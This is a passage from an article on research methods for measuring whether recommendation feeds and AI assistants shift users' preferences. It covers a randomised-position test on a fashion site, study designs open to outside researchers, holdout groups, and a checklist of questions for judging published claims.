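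*Regions of indistinguishability*, the paper's term for combinations of α₀ and α₁ that can't be distinguished with a given sample, are a problem in practice. The authors applied the test to logs from a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommendations at random in the left, centre or right position. Position affected clicks in the men's section (p = 0.014) but had no detectable effect in the women's (p = 0.87). The effect in the men's section was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records.

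A positive result establishes that predictions, or the actions based on them, affect outcomes. It doesn't show a change in preference unless the outcome is a measure of preference. A negative result establishes even less, because the test compares averages and would miss the effect of a label that encourages half the population and discourages the other half equally. The test also leaves out the effect of outcomes on the system.

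### What outsiders can do

Researchers without access to a platform can still run much of the per-user design. A browser extension like the one used to rerank hostile posts on X could hold the share of cooking videos fixed for some participants. For others, it could add a set number of cooking videos to whatever the platform sends, while the platform keeps learning from their behaviour. Outsiders can't restore an old profile, but some services let users clear their history, which partly serves the same purpose. Phone apps are harder to alter than websites, so participants would have to do most of their browsing on a computer.

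Assistants are easier to study because a research team can build its own chat application on a commercial model, write the instructions that determine exposure, and turn a memory system on or off. The team can then run all four cells without the provider's help. To study a shared-model loop, it can take a model with publicly available weights and retrain it on participants' ratings, though this won't show how a company's own retraining works.

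Outsiders can also use experiments that companies have already run. Public logs with randomised recommendations, like those from the fashion site, show short-term effects on behaviour. Platforms often keep a long-running *holdout group*, like the one in Netflix's holdback test. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis used one at Facebook to study life without ads and noted that people can take a while to adjust their behaviour. A survey of such a group could measure preferences after years of different exposure, though researchers usually couldn't tell which of the many withheld features made the difference. Regulators who want evidence on preference change could start by asking platforms to let independent researchers survey these groups.

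### A checklist for published claims

Few studies would pass every test below, but which failures matter depends on the claim. For example, a study with no follow-up can still show that a feed affects people's answers on the day, but it can't support a claim about lasting preferences.

| Question | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|
| What did the study measure? | It treats clicks, watch time or the platform's own profile as preference |
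| Compared with what? | It names no alternative feed or assistant |
| Who decided which version people got? | Users chose for themselves, or the system chose for them |
| Did exposure differ between the groups? | It reports no effect but never recorded what people saw |
| Could the system respond to users? | It presents a result from a frozen system as the effect of a live one |
| When did the last survey take place? | It surveyed people only once, as the exposure ended |
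| Did the researchers switch exposure both on and off? | It calls a change permanent, or a feed harmless, after testing one direction |
| Did both groups' data train the same model? | It counts millions of users but only one or two models |
| Who dropped out? | More people left one group than the other, or the study analyses only those who stayed |
| Which effects can it rule out? | It says "no effect" without giving an interval |
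| Did it look beyond the average? | People could have moved in opposite directions |
| Did it test both arrows? | It claims a feedback loop but shows only that the system influences users |
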